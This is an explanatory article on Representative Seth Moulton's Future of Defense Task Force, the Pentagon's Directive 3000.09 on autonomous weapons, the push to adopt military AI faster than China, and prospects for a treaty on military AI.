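# Representative Seth Moulton on autonomous weapons and the Future of Defense Task Force

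## Moulton, Banks and the 2020 task force

Seth Moulton is a Democratic US representative from Massachusetts and a former Marine infantry officer who served in Iraq. In 2019 and 2020, he and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the Future of Defense Task Force, a group of eight House members who studied how the United States should prepare for military competition with China and Russia. In their report, the members recommended that the country win a race in artificial intelligence (AI) and, in the next recommendation, that it lead the way to a global treaty limiting AI. Both recommendations cover autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person approving each attack.

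Moulton sits on the House Armed Services Committee, where he is the senior Democrat on the subcommittee for strategic forces (nuclear weapons, missile defense and military space), and on the House select committee on China. Instead of seeking another House term, he challenged Senator Ed Markey in the Democratic primary of September 1, 2026, and lost, so he will leave the House in January 2027. Lee (2026) reported in *80-Year-Old Sen. Ed Markey Holds Off Younger Challenger in Democratic Primary* that Markey had 64.9% of the vote and Moulton 35.1% with about 96% of the ballots counted.

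Banks has already left the House for the Senate, after Indiana voters elected him in 2024. He served in Afghanistan with the Navy Reserve, and the co-chairs drew attention to their common background. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *'We've both been downrange'* (2019) is a quote from Banks, and "downrange" is soldiers' slang for deployed. He thought that recent service gave the two men a different perspective on the job.

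The House Armed Services Committee oversees the Pentagon and each year drafts its version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets military policy and authorizes military programs. Separate appropriations bills supply the money. Committee members debate the draft and vote on amendments at a session called the markup. The Senate Armed Services Committee writes its own version, and negotiators from the two chambers settle the differences. The House committee's *Defense Bill Goes to Conference and House Leadership Announces Conferees* lists Moulton among the House negotiators for the fiscal 2020 act. Most of the military AI provisions that Congress has enacted went through the NDAA, so a task force that wants its ideas to become law generally has to get them into that bill.

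### How the task force worked

Adam Smith, the Washington Democrat who then chaired the committee, and Mac Thornberry of Texas, its senior Republican, created the task force in October 2019. Committee leaders can create one for a subject that cuts across several subcommittees or that members think deserves special attention (House Armed Services Committee, 2019). The group had three months, with an option of three more. Moulton served with fellow Democrats Susan Davis of California, Chrissy Houlahan of Pennsylvania and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, and Banks with fellow Republicans Scott DesJarlais of Tennessee, Paul Mitchell of Michigan and Michael Waltz of Florida. Moulton remarked on the even split, which is unusual for a House panel, at the second hearing (House Armed Services Committee, *Supercharging the Innovation Base*, 2022).

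The task force held two hearings. At the first, on October 29, 2019, members questioned Michèle Flournoy, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, and Jim Talent, a former senator, about how the United States might win a future war. At the second, on February 5, 2020, they heard from Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association, Raj Shah, who had run the Pentagon's office for working with technology startups, and Chris Brose of Anduril, a company that builds autonomous weapons. Banks said at the second hearing that the task force had just passed its halfway point and had spent its first three months on autonomous systems, biotechnology, cyber operations, AI and hypersonic missiles.

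The rest of the task force's work consisted of briefings and travel. The Future of Defense Task Force (2020) named 24 briefers in its final report, including Lieutenant General John Shanahan, who directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and Elsa Kania, a Georgetown University researcher who studies the Chinese military. Members attended security conferences in Halifax and Munich and traveled to Vietnam, Cambodia, Thailand, Djibouti, Kenya, and the technology hubs of Silicon Valley and Boston.

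Nearly everyone on the list of briefers and witnesses came from the armed forces, the Pentagon, the defense and technology industries, or research bodies that work with them. Nobody represented a humanitarian or disarmament organization. These were reasonable sources on what the military could buy and what China was building, but they gave the members little basis for judging whether the world should restrict autonomous weapons, which the members also wrote about.

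The report came out on September 29, 2020. The task force described its work as a six-month investigation, but Brookings' *The Future of Defense Task Force's final report* (2020), an account of an event with the co-chairs the next day, says the members studied for nearly a year. The two figures probably cover different periods, since the last trip on the task force's list ended on February 21, 2020, seven months before the report.

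The report has 11 findings and 14 recommendations. The first finding is that China will be the country's greatest economic and military rival for the next two or three decades, while Russia is the more immediate danger. The recommendations extend well beyond AI to supply chains, national service, science funding, the State Department's budget and a new authorization for the use of military force. Moulton's office later counted 55 recommendations by including the sub-points. None were binding on the Pentagon or the committee that had commissioned the report. The members asked readers to treat it as a white paper and called it "neither exhaustive nor conclusive".

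### Four paragraphs on lethal autonomous weapons

The main passage on lethal autonomous weapons takes up four paragraphs of an 81-page document. The members took their definition from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons: a weapon that, once activated, will "select and engage targets without further human intervention". They used a looser definition in a list of emerging technologies a few pages earlier, describing a system that can engage and destroy a target "without human control". Under the Pentagon's definition, a commander may have chosen the time, the place and the kind of target before activating the weapon, and few people would call that an absence of human control.

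The members thought autonomous weapons might reduce casualties by telling combatants from civilians more accurately, but feared that an army might use them indiscriminately "on a new and horrific scale". They expected advances in robotics and AI to make the weapons more precise and more lethal, especially in swarms, where large numbers of machines overwhelm a target. They thought development was still at an early stage, but were certain that adversaries were working on such weapons. They also noted that the United States was investing broadly in military autonomy, and considered defenses against the weapons equally important.

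They then reported that about 25 countries had called for a ban and that the United States opposed one, arguing that the weapons would improve targeting and spare civilians. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) lists approximately 30 countries calling for a ban, along with 165 nongovernmental organizations. The US government still does not support one.

The members make their sharpest remark at the end, where they observe that the Pentagon's policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but what counts as appropriate "is open to broad interpretation". The task force proposed neither a ban on lethal autonomous weapons nor any change to Directive 3000.09, and its 14 recommendations do not mention these weapons by name. The closest are the first, which would require every major weapons program to evaluate at least one AI or autonomous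 alternative before receiving money, and the second, which calls for a treaty on the civilian and military use of AI in general. The members wrote that lawmakers would need to weigh the moral, ethical and legal factors, but did not do so themselves. This may be because the four Democrats and four Republicans found it easier to agree on a description of the dispute than on a position.

### What the directive requires

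Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 to make accidents less likely and less damaging. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the Pentagon was concerned about human error, software mistakes, lost communications and enemy hacking, any of which could lead a weapon to attack an unintended target. The directive sets conditions for building and using lethal autonomous weapons but does not prohibit them, contrary to a common belief.

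It classifies weapons by the human operator's role, not by the machine's sophistication. A semi-autonomous weapon, with a human "in the loop", engages only targets that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised weapon, with a human "on the loop", can engage targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. A lethal autonomous weapon, with the human "out of the loop", needs no further intervention after activation.

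In a 2023 interview with GBH, Boston's public broadcaster, Moulton called the Patriot missile system, which Ukraine was using to shoot down Russian missiles, "mainly autonomous." He said it acquires targets on its own, but a human operator still has to push the button before it fires at an incoming missile. Under the directive's definitions, the weapon he described is semi-autonomous because a person decides on each engagement. If the same battery fired by itself while an operator watched and could halt it, it would be a supervised weapon. If the operator could not intervene, it would be a lethal autonomous weapon. The radar, the missile and much of the software could be identical in all three cases.

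In the interview, Moulton worried about how quickly recent advances in AI were moving militaries toward the far end of that range. He also understood the appeal, since a commander can send a robot forward "instead of a young American".

The directive requires every weapon it covers to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service explains that this means broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. The flexibility that the task force noticed is deliberate. A 2018 US government white paper described "appropriate" as a flexible term because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and setting. This reasoning has some merit, since a ship's crew with seconds to stop a missile cannot deliberate as a pilot over a city can.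 The weakness is that the directive sets no minimum, so a critic who thinks a weapon leaves too little to human judgment has no fixed standard to measure it against.

The testing requirements are more definite. Developers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and tries to defeat it. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or get further instructions from the operator. If its behavior changes, for instance through machine learning, testers must examine it again.

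Certain weapons also need approval from senior officials at two stages. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research and engineering must all approve the weapon. Before it goes to the troops, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

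It is hard to tell from outside how strict all this is in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson quoted in DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. Congress has since required an annual report on the lethal autonomous weapons that the United States approves and deploys, and notice of any waiver. The reports and notices go to lawmakers, so the public knows little more than before.

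### The 2023 revision and the 2026 order

The Pentagon reissued the directive in January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023). The acknowledgements of the task force's report name both Carter and Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who approved the new directive. The overlap reflects how small the defense policy community is, and isn't evidence that the report influenced the revision. The new text ties the use of AI in weapons to a set of ethical principles that the Pentagon had adopted in 2020. Garamone (2023) reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that operators still have to act with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The directive also keeps the phrase that the task force had found open to broad interpretation.

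A further revision is now due. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days, which ended in early September, to update the directive and told it to review the text every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, points out that the policy had never before had a fixed revision cycle. The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued that the definitions should be tightened because people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, supervised and lethal autonomous weapons.

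A Pentagon official added to the confusion in June by telling NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". This is wrong about the policy, because the directive defines out-of-the-loop weapons and sets out how officials may approve them. The official's statement may still be true of the weapons now in service.

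Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the memorandum, concerned that a rapid update would put American troops and allies at risk. He asked what safeguards there would be if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed the judgment of commanders and operators. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusts the military to want weapons that work reliably. But he would like Congress to put the human role in decisions about force into a statute, which, unlike a directive, a defense secretary cannot rewrite.

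The directive also does not cover the AI that the US military now uses to help plan strikes and pick targets, which people then attack with ordinary missiles and bombs. Tighter definitions of autonomous weapons would not close this gap, because the directive governs only weapons. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said the Pentagon had relied heavily on such software in the 2026 war with Iran. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA would make the Pentagon write rules for those tools too, which Clark thought would be a "big change".

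## The case for adopting military AI faster than China

In 2020 the task force feared that the Pentagon would adopt AI too slowly, whereas Gallego feared in 2026 that it would field autonomous weapons too quickly. The task force's members believed that AI would help determine who wins future wars, that China was bringing it into its armed forces, and that the Pentagon was too attached to older weapons to keep up. In the first of their 14 recommendations, on adopting AI, they called on the United States to "undertake and win" the AI race, with the Manhattan Project, the Second World War program that built the atomic bomb, as the model.

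### Why second place might be costly

The Future of Defense Task Force wrote that the winner of the AI race would hold "a critical, and perhaps insurmountable, military and economic advantage". The members expected the military advantage to come from speed. In an age of "algorithmic warfare", they thought, the side with better data, computing power and connections would make decisions faster, and the size of an army or the range of its missiles would matter less. A slower army could not catch up just by buying more tanks, because it would have to rebuild its networks and retrain its people while its opponent kept improving.

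The task force's evidence on China began with a 2017 plan in which the Chinese government set out to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its members thought China clearly intended to use AI militarily. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, the Chinese state can draw on companies and universities for its armed forces, whereas the Pentagon has to persuade American firms to work with it. In 2018, Google stepped away from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project, after some employees objected.

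China's annual spending on research and development also rose, from roughly $200 billion in 2010 to nearly $500 billion in 2017, while the US share of the world total fell from 69% in 1960 to 28% in 2017. The members feared that China's exports of surveillance technology would spread mass data collection and human rights abuses. More than a third of all countries already used some form of AI surveillance.

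This is better evidence of China's ambition than of its military strength. The research totals cover everything from medicines to car engines, and the American share fell partly because other countries grew richer. The members claimed that experts agreed China could overtake the United States militarily in as few as five years, but their footnote cites a single magazine article. They also cited Chris Brose, one of their witnesses, who had written that the United States lost nearly every wargame against China over the previous decade. The causes he gave had more to do with distance, exposed bases and vulnerable satellites than with AI.

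The claim that a lead in AI would be "perhaps insurmountable" is the weakest part of the argument, because the members gave no reason why such a lead should last. The Manhattan Project is an awkward precedent, since the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949, only four years after the United States. But the case for faster adoption doesn't depend on a permanent lead. A temporary one might be enough to decide a war over Taiwan if the war began while Chinese forces could find and hit targets faster than American forces.

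### New rules for buying weapons

All three parts of the adoption recommendation concern acquisition, the process by which the Pentagon develops and buys equipment. The first would require evaluating an AI or autonomous alternative before funding any "major defense acquisition program", the Pentagon's category for its most expensive projects. The second would require new programs in this category to be "AI-ready" and to fit into the networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. The third would give the Pentagon wider authority to evaluate mature technology, so that it could buy useful things sooner and more cheaply.

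Suppose the Navy plans a new crewed aircraft to find enemy ships far out in the Pacific. Officials might compare only crewed designs, judging them on range, sensors and price. The first rule would require them to also examine an alternative such as a group of small pilotless aircraft that search together. These aircraft need no cockpit or life support, and a commander can accept losing a few, but they may be easier to jam and worse at telling whether an unclear radar contact is a warship or a fishing boat. The Navy could still choose the crewed aircraft, because the rule only requires officials to consider an alternative.

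The second rule would then apply to the aircraft the Navy chose. The recommendation does not define "AI-ready", but presumably the aircraft would need spare computing power, software that engineers can replace, and a way to share its data. The third rule would help if a company already had a suitable drone flying. Engineers rate a technology's maturity on a nine-step scale, and officials could test a drone at the top of that scale before paying anyone to develop a new one.

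The co-chairs defended the recommendation at a Hudson Institute event in October 2020, where their hosts were sympathetic but had doubts (Clark and Patt, 2020, *Rising to the Challenge*). Dan Patt pointed out that major programs very often start with an old concept and improve its performance. In the Navy example, officials might hold the drones to requirements written for a crewed aircraft, then reject them for falling short. Patt wanted a way to explore new concepts before a program committed to an old one. Banks replied that the rule was "just the start". Moulton wanted the services to work out how they intend to fight and then choose technology to match. That is a good answer to Patt, but the first rule doesn't require it.

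Bryan Clark questioned the Manhattan Project as a model, because AI already exists and the Pentagon's task is to adapt it. Moulton thought the analogy held because physicists already understood nuclear technology in the 1940s, and the race was to put it to use before Germany did. He has a point about the physics, but the bomb program was also a single secret effort with an enormous budget. A month earlier, at the Brookings event, Moulton had said the members "literally" wanted an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, yet the adoption recommendation contains three purchasing rules and no budget for AI.

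### Research money and old weapons

Elsewhere in their report, the members did set spending targets, but for science in general. They wanted the country to spend at least 1% of its gross domestic product on basic, government-supported research and development, which was about $210 billion a year when US output was around $21 trillion. They also wanted the Pentagon to spend 3.4% of its budget on science and technology, as the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, had recommended. That is roughly $25 billion of the 2019 defense budget of about $730 billion. Each service would spend a further 1% of its own budget on integrating new technology.

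The members argued that companies tend to fund products they can sell soon, leaving the government to pay for riskier work like the research that produced stealth aircraft and the internet. The Pentagon's share of the world's research and development spending fell from 36% in 1960 to less than 4% in 2016. The larger target depends mostly on the civilian budget, so the Armed Services Committee could not have met it alone.

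Moulton thought the Pentagon was also underfunding the offices that bring in commercial technology. According to GCN, a trade publication on government technology, he compared the $41 million budget of the Defense Innovation Unit, which works with startups, to the initial funding of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), worth $4.5 billion in today's dollars. "We cannot expect the same success without the same level of commitment," he said.

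The members wanted to take much of the money from legacy platforms, the older ships, aircraft and vehicles that they expected to make up 70% of the military's systems in 2030. Michèle Flournoy had asked them whether the Pentagon might do more good by spending the price of one aircraft carrier on surveillance drones, refueling, electronic warfare and long-range weapons. Moulton told the Hudson audience that many new technologies cost less than the systems they would replace, and that the hard part was getting rid of the old systems.

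*Pentagon Is Clinging to Aging Technologies, House Panel Warns* (2020), a news article that Moulton's office reposted, explains that retiring a weapon often means closing a factory or base, and members of Congress defend the jobs in their districts. The task force proposed that the RAND Corporation, a research organization, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, study which platforms would still be useful over the next 50 years. It did not name any systems to retire itself. Banks said this was because, if the decision were left to Congress, "it will never happen". But a panel would then turn the studies into recommendations, and its members would come from Congress, the Pentagon and the defense industry, the groups with the most to lose from retiring weapons.

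### Banks on attitudes, Moulton on pilots and Ukraine

Banks mainly blamed the Pentagon's culture. At Brookings he called the problem "far more attitudinal and far less structural", since Congress had already given the Pentagon flexible buying powers that it rarely used. He accepted that Congress was partly responsible, because members punish officials whose experiments fail. He cared so much about the acquisition rule because he saw acquisition as the one place where Congress could force a change in attitude. But officials who do not want an autonomous alternative can evaluate one badly, and according to GCN, Banks himself told the Brookings audience that real change had to come from the defense secretary.

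His other main concern was theft. The FBI and technology executives in Silicon Valley had told him about Chinese efforts to take intellectual property and sometimes whole businesses, so he wanted to strengthen the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies. The task force recommended that the committee's reviews cover more industries relevant to AI and autonomy. Banks later pursued the same aim with a bill on chip exports. Protecting American technology complements adopting it faster, because a rival that can copy it may put it to military use before the Pentagon does.

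Moulton preferred examples from combat, real or simulated. DefenseScoop's *HASC lawmaker Seth Moulton urges faster adoption — and more restraint* reported that in November 2022 he cited the AlphaDogfight Trials to show that AI can beat human pilots. DARPA ran the trials to see whether software could win a close-range fight between simulated F-16 fighters. Eight teams entered algorithms, which first flew against five computer-controlled opponents. On August 20, 2020, the winning program, by Heron Systems, beat an Air Force pilot 5–0, according to *Heron Systems' AI defeats human pilot in US DARPA AlphaDogfight Trials* (Host, 2020).

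The score overstates how well the program would do in a real dogfight. The fight took place entirely in a simulator, and Aviation Today (2020) reported from the event that the program had perfect information about both aircraft, which no pilot ever has in a war. DARPA (2020) treated the result as a foundation for tests on real aircraft that would also measure how far pilots trusted the software. Moulton drew a much broader conclusion: "No matter how you look at it, the AI wins." He added that computers already fly perhaps 90% of a commercial flight. But an airliner follows a known route with help from air traffic controllers, and nobody is trying to deceive its sensors. The trials support his narrower point that the Pentagon should develop more pilotless aircraft, and they would have been a good reason to include one in the Navy's comparison.

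In 2023, Moulton told The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that the war in Ukraine had "completely validated" the task force. He said the Ukrainians were succeeding because they had embraced new technology while Russia fought "like it's 1985", and that where neither side had embraced it, the result was trench warfare at a terrible cost. He counted both Ukrainian success and stalemate as support for his view, so it is hard to see what could have counted against it. The Patriot missiles he praised to GBH that year also belong to a system from the 1980s. Better evidence for his view came later. By 2026, CSIS described software that directs forces and selects targets as something both Ukraine and Russia had fielded, and urged the US military to close the gap faster. If so, Russia has modernized since Moulton's remarks, which strengthens the case for faster adoption.

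Moulton wanted the military services to speed up AI adoption themselves, without detailed management by Congress. A draft House bill in 2023 aimed to speed up and govern the Pentagon's use of AI, but he told The Cipher Brief that "top-down Pentagon regulation could actually slow us down further". He had been privately urging the heads of the services to get ahead of the Pentagon and compete to adopt AI first. His model was the Marine Corps, which had redesigned itself for a conflict with China without waiting for instructions.

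He admitted that competition might waste money and duplicate work. Competition also fits poorly with the shared networks in the second part of the adoption recommendation. Moulton had described the danger at the Hudson event. He had seen an Air Force software team build a cheap, effective supply system for the F-35 fighter, and his first question was how the other services flying the F-35 would get it.

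### Does a race reward haste?

Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09, argued in the Foreign Affairs article *Killer Apps* (2019) that falling behind is less dangerous than the belief in a race, which can push every country to deploy unsafe AI. A government that thinks its rival is close has a reason to cut testing short, and the rival, seeing this, has a reason to do the same. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at the University of Cambridge, had argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that the language of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing yet, because it crowds out careful thought and cooperation.

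The co-chairs' rhetoric is open to this criticism. Moulton said at Brookings that he hoped to "strike fear" in the public and in Congress, and Banks wanted officials to fail more and fail fast. But a supporter could reasonably reply that China announced its plan three years before the task force reported, so American silence would not have stopped the competition. Failing fast in development is also less dangerous than failing in combat, where a bad weapon may kill the wrong people instead of just wasting money. The adoption recommendation would change what officials consider before they fund a program, and the directive's testing requirements would still apply before a weapon reached the troops.

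This reply works only if testing keeps pace with spending. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received about $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts (2026). The request is roughly 240 times the earlier amount. Gallego asked whether the group had any dedicated staff to analyze and reduce civilian harm as it develops, tests and fields weapons. Scharre's worry is more serious for an increase of this size than for anything the task force proposed.

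### The two countries at the end of 2026

Moulton said in 2020 that the United States was losing the race "right now, today". In 2023 he told The Cipher Brief that the country was leading in AI but that the Pentagon was "unquestionably way behind". Both statements can be true, because a country can build the best models while its military barely uses them.

The United States is slightly ahead of China in model quality. The strongest public models are American and closed, meaning outsiders can use them but not download them. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to match the earlier scores of closed ones. On December 3, 2026, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

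Other measures give a somewhat wider gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average gap of about four months from the research group Epoch AI. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity, which has military uses, at six to seven months. None of these figures compares the two countries directly. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, and Chinese developers may hold some back too. But the figures are hard to reconcile with an insurmountable lead for anyone. They also suggest that using a model well may matter more than having it first, which supports the task force's emphasis on adoption.

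The Pentagon has made a lot of progress in adopting AI since 2020. A January 2026 strategy memo, issued under the Pentagon's new name, is headed "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" (Department of War, 2026). Every combatant command, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or a field such as cyber warfare, already uses the Maven Smart System, Palantir's digital map and mission control platform. The Pentagon planned to give the system stable funding as a permanent program, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). This is strong evidence that American commanders use AI, but it doesn't show whether they use it better than Chinese commanders do.

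On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Its job will be to advance autonomous and robotic systems across the services (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines and a goal of starting operations by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

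Hegseth has mostly taken the centralized approach that Moulton distrusted. In July he also put one official in charge of nearly all drone programs, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth creates autonomy czar to manage almost all drone efforts* (2026). The services keep some role, since each will set up its own component of the new command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). Central control should make it easier to connect the services' systems, but it may reduce the rivalry that Moulton hoped would drive them. The command's start-up money was to come from a budget bill whose passage was in doubt in late October, according to *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026).

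## The case for a Geneva-style treaty on military AI

In its second recommendation, the task force proposed a global treaty on the military use of AI. The members wanted the United States to lead the drafting and ratification because of its commitment to human rights. The Pentagon has made far more progress in adopting AI than any US administration has made toward such a treaty.

### What the treaty would cover

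The Future of Defense Task Force wanted democracies to lead in creating the treaty. The treaty would limit harmful uses of AI and include a code of ethics and privacy protections, so it would cover civilian AI as well as weapons. Countries could amend it as the technology changed. Its stated goal would be for every nation to sign, "especially those that are developing and employing AI".

It would be hard for democracies to write the treaty and get everyone to sign it. The task force found that the United States and its democratic allies must "set and enforce" the norms for new technologies. China is the rival a treaty most needs to include, and the task force also criticized it for exporting surveillance technology. The Chinese government would have to accept privacy rules that other countries had written partly with China in mind.

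Allowing amendments is more practical. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can make technical changes by a simplified procedure, and in 2019 they added the Novichok nerve agents to their list of controlled chemicals. But AI changes faster than chemistry, and a treaty that named particular techniques might be out of date before enough countries had ratified it.

The task force named three existing agreements as models. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 protect prisoners, the wounded and civilians, and oblige countries to prosecute serious violations, but they mostly don't restrict which weapons armies can own. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans the production and possession, as well as the use, of a whole class of weapon, and an international organization inspects member countries. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five countries that had tested a nuclear device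 before 1967 keep their weapons while promising to work toward disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections of their nuclear material in return for help with peaceful nuclear technology.

Under rules like the Geneva Conventions, an army could own a drone that finds and attacks soldiers by itself, and could use it in ways that spared civilians. Under a ban like the one on chemical weapons, no army could have such a drone, and inspectors would look for hidden ones. Under an arrangement like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, a few powers, presumably including the United States and China, could keep these drones while everyone else promised not to build them. The task force did not choose among the three, so it is unclear whether its members wanted to regulate such drones, outlaw them or reserve them for a few countries.

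### Moulton's two principles

Moulton later described something narrower. In May 2023 he wrote in The Boston Globe that "AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons", and he told GBH that week that the United States should help set international standards, "like a Geneva Conventions of AI". In an interview with The Cipher Brief the same month, he said his two main concerns were "AI that kills without human, and therefore moral, decision making" and AI programmed to disregard the established rules of war, such as those that limit civilian casualties. He called this his quick take and thought there were probably more principles to add.

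His first principle is stricter than Directive 3000.09, which lets officials approve lethal autonomous weapons. It also needs to define what counts as deciding to kill. If a commander sends a drone to patrol a stretch of front line for an hour and attack any tank it finds, a person has chosen the time, place and type of target, but nobody has decided to kill the crew of a particular tank. Air defenses raise the same difficulty. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence to Modern Weaponry* (2025), a set of essays by Bradley Boyd, Ariel Conn and Lena Trabucco, Boyd points out that the Patriot and the Navy's Close-In Weapon System can engage targets by themselves if their operators allow it. They have done so for decades without causing much international concern, even after catastrophic mistakes.

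The second principle is less demanding, because using a weapon built to ignore civilians already breaks the law of war. A treaty could still help by making governments check for such a design before they field a weapon.

Moulton also wanted to regulate only the most dangerous uses of AI, and the extreme cases he named to GBH were warfare and disinformation. He thought trying to keep up with every innovation in the industry "sounds hopeless", and he did not want to slow down research that might cure cancer. His narrower approach leaves out most of the civilian half of the 2020 recommendation. That probably makes an agreement easier to reach, since governments could discuss weapons without first settling their differences over privacy.

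### The argument from unequal restraint

Moulton has called an effort to set the rules "a national security imperative, not just a human imperative". He made the strategic case at the Hudson Institute in November 2022, in remarks that DefenseScoop reported. He expects the United States to restrain its AI weapons whatever other countries do, because Americans care about civilian casualties. He believes China cares less and will accept fewer restraints, so its weapons will "probably be more lethal" and the United States will lose. Common rules would hold China to limits that American forces would observe anyway.

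In a 2023 Fox News interview, he applied the same reasoning to Russia. He called the lack of work on an agreement a "strategic mistake" and wanted one "before everybody's AI gets a lot better", because the United States stood to lose an advantage by waiting.

This argument could persuade someone who has no interest in humanitarian law, but a more lethal weapon is not always more useful, and killing civilians rarely wins a battle. Restraint is a greater military disadvantage when it slows a weapon down or makes it depend on a radio link. If an enemy jams the link, a drone that needs a person's approval has to turn back or wait, while one that doesn't can attack. Moulton's reasoning therefore supports his first principle better than his second.

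It also depends on the United States restraining itself. Moulton told Fox News that he trusted his own country not to let AI make military decisions on its own, but did not trust China or Russia. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) is much more pessimistic. In February 2026 the Pentagon rejected terms from the AI company Anthropic that barred the use of its products for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Human Rights Watch also says the Pentagon's January strategy memo "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment. But that requirement is in the directive, and the Pentagon had not published a replacement directive by late September. American restraint looks less certain than it did in 2023, but it has not disappeared.

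### Why would China or Russia sign?

If China and Russia care as little about civilians as Moulton believes, they would gain little from a humanitarian treaty. If having fewer limits also gives them an advantage, they have a reason to refuse one. And if the United States will restrain itself anyway, as Moulton assumes, they can have American restraint without signing. American negotiators would have more to trade if they could credibly threaten to loosen their country's limits.

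Suppose instead that both sides would loosen their limits if doing so gave them an advantage. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) describes governments as facing a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by breaking a deal, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept it. Say that the United States and China would each prefer a world where a person approves every strike. The United States could have faster weapons than China by ignoring the rule if China follows it, and would have slower ones by following the rule if China ignores it. China faces the same choice, so both are tempted to ignore the rule. A treaty can change this if each side can detect and punish the other's cheating.

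Moulton argues that imperfect agreements still help. He accepted that countries cheat at the edges, but told Fox News that the Geneva Conventions have "helped a lot." They can influence even a ruthless government because an army that mistreats its prisoners has to worry about how the enemy will treat its own captured soldiers. This deterrent works best when each side can see what the other is doing, which is much easier with prisoners than with software.

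Even governments that distrust each other can fear the same accident. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* discusses how the United States and China agreed that AI should never decide to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is very close to Moulton's first principle, applied to one weapon, and each government could want it without caring about the other's civilians. But it is a political commitment without inspections, and both sides gave up little by making it, since neither wanted to hand that decision to a machine.

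China's objections to wider agreements reflect more than indifference to civilians. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* cites a Chinese analyst, Jin, who says Beijing finds phrases like "responsible use" vague and sees nothing to offset the advantage of countries that developed the technology first. Beijing fears that such rules would entrench Western dominance. These objections may be partly an excuse, but they suggest that China would want something in return for signing. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered its members peaceful nuclear technology, whereas Washington has been trying to keep advanced AI chips from China.

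### Nuclear weapons, blinding lasers and software

Moulton's favorite precedent is nuclear arms control. At the Hudson event, he warned that AI-enabled weapons might become even more dangerous than atomic ones. He told The Cipher Brief that the world had united to limit nuclear weapons shortly after their discovery, with scientists leading much of the effort. In his view, the agreements have prevented the use of nuclear weapons ever since.

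This makes the history sound quicker and tidier than it was. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after Hiroshima, when five countries already had the bomb. India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested nuclear weapons since. Nobody has used one in war since 1945, but fear of retaliation probably deserves at least as much credit for that as any treaty. Still, Cold War rivals did negotiate, so hostility alone doesn't make agreement impossible.

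The technologies also differ. A nuclear bomb requires scarce material and large plants, and testing one causes detectable tremors, while anyone with a copy of an AI program can run it. Stanford FSI's *Today's AI Threat* argues that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack is misleadingly simple and risks repeating the all-or-nothing thinking that made the nuclear arms race dangerous. Autonomous weapons are more likely to spread through many small attacks than to appear in one unmistakable explosion, so governments may never all be alarmed at the same time. Moulton worried that it might take "a terrible disaster" before people took the warnings seriously.

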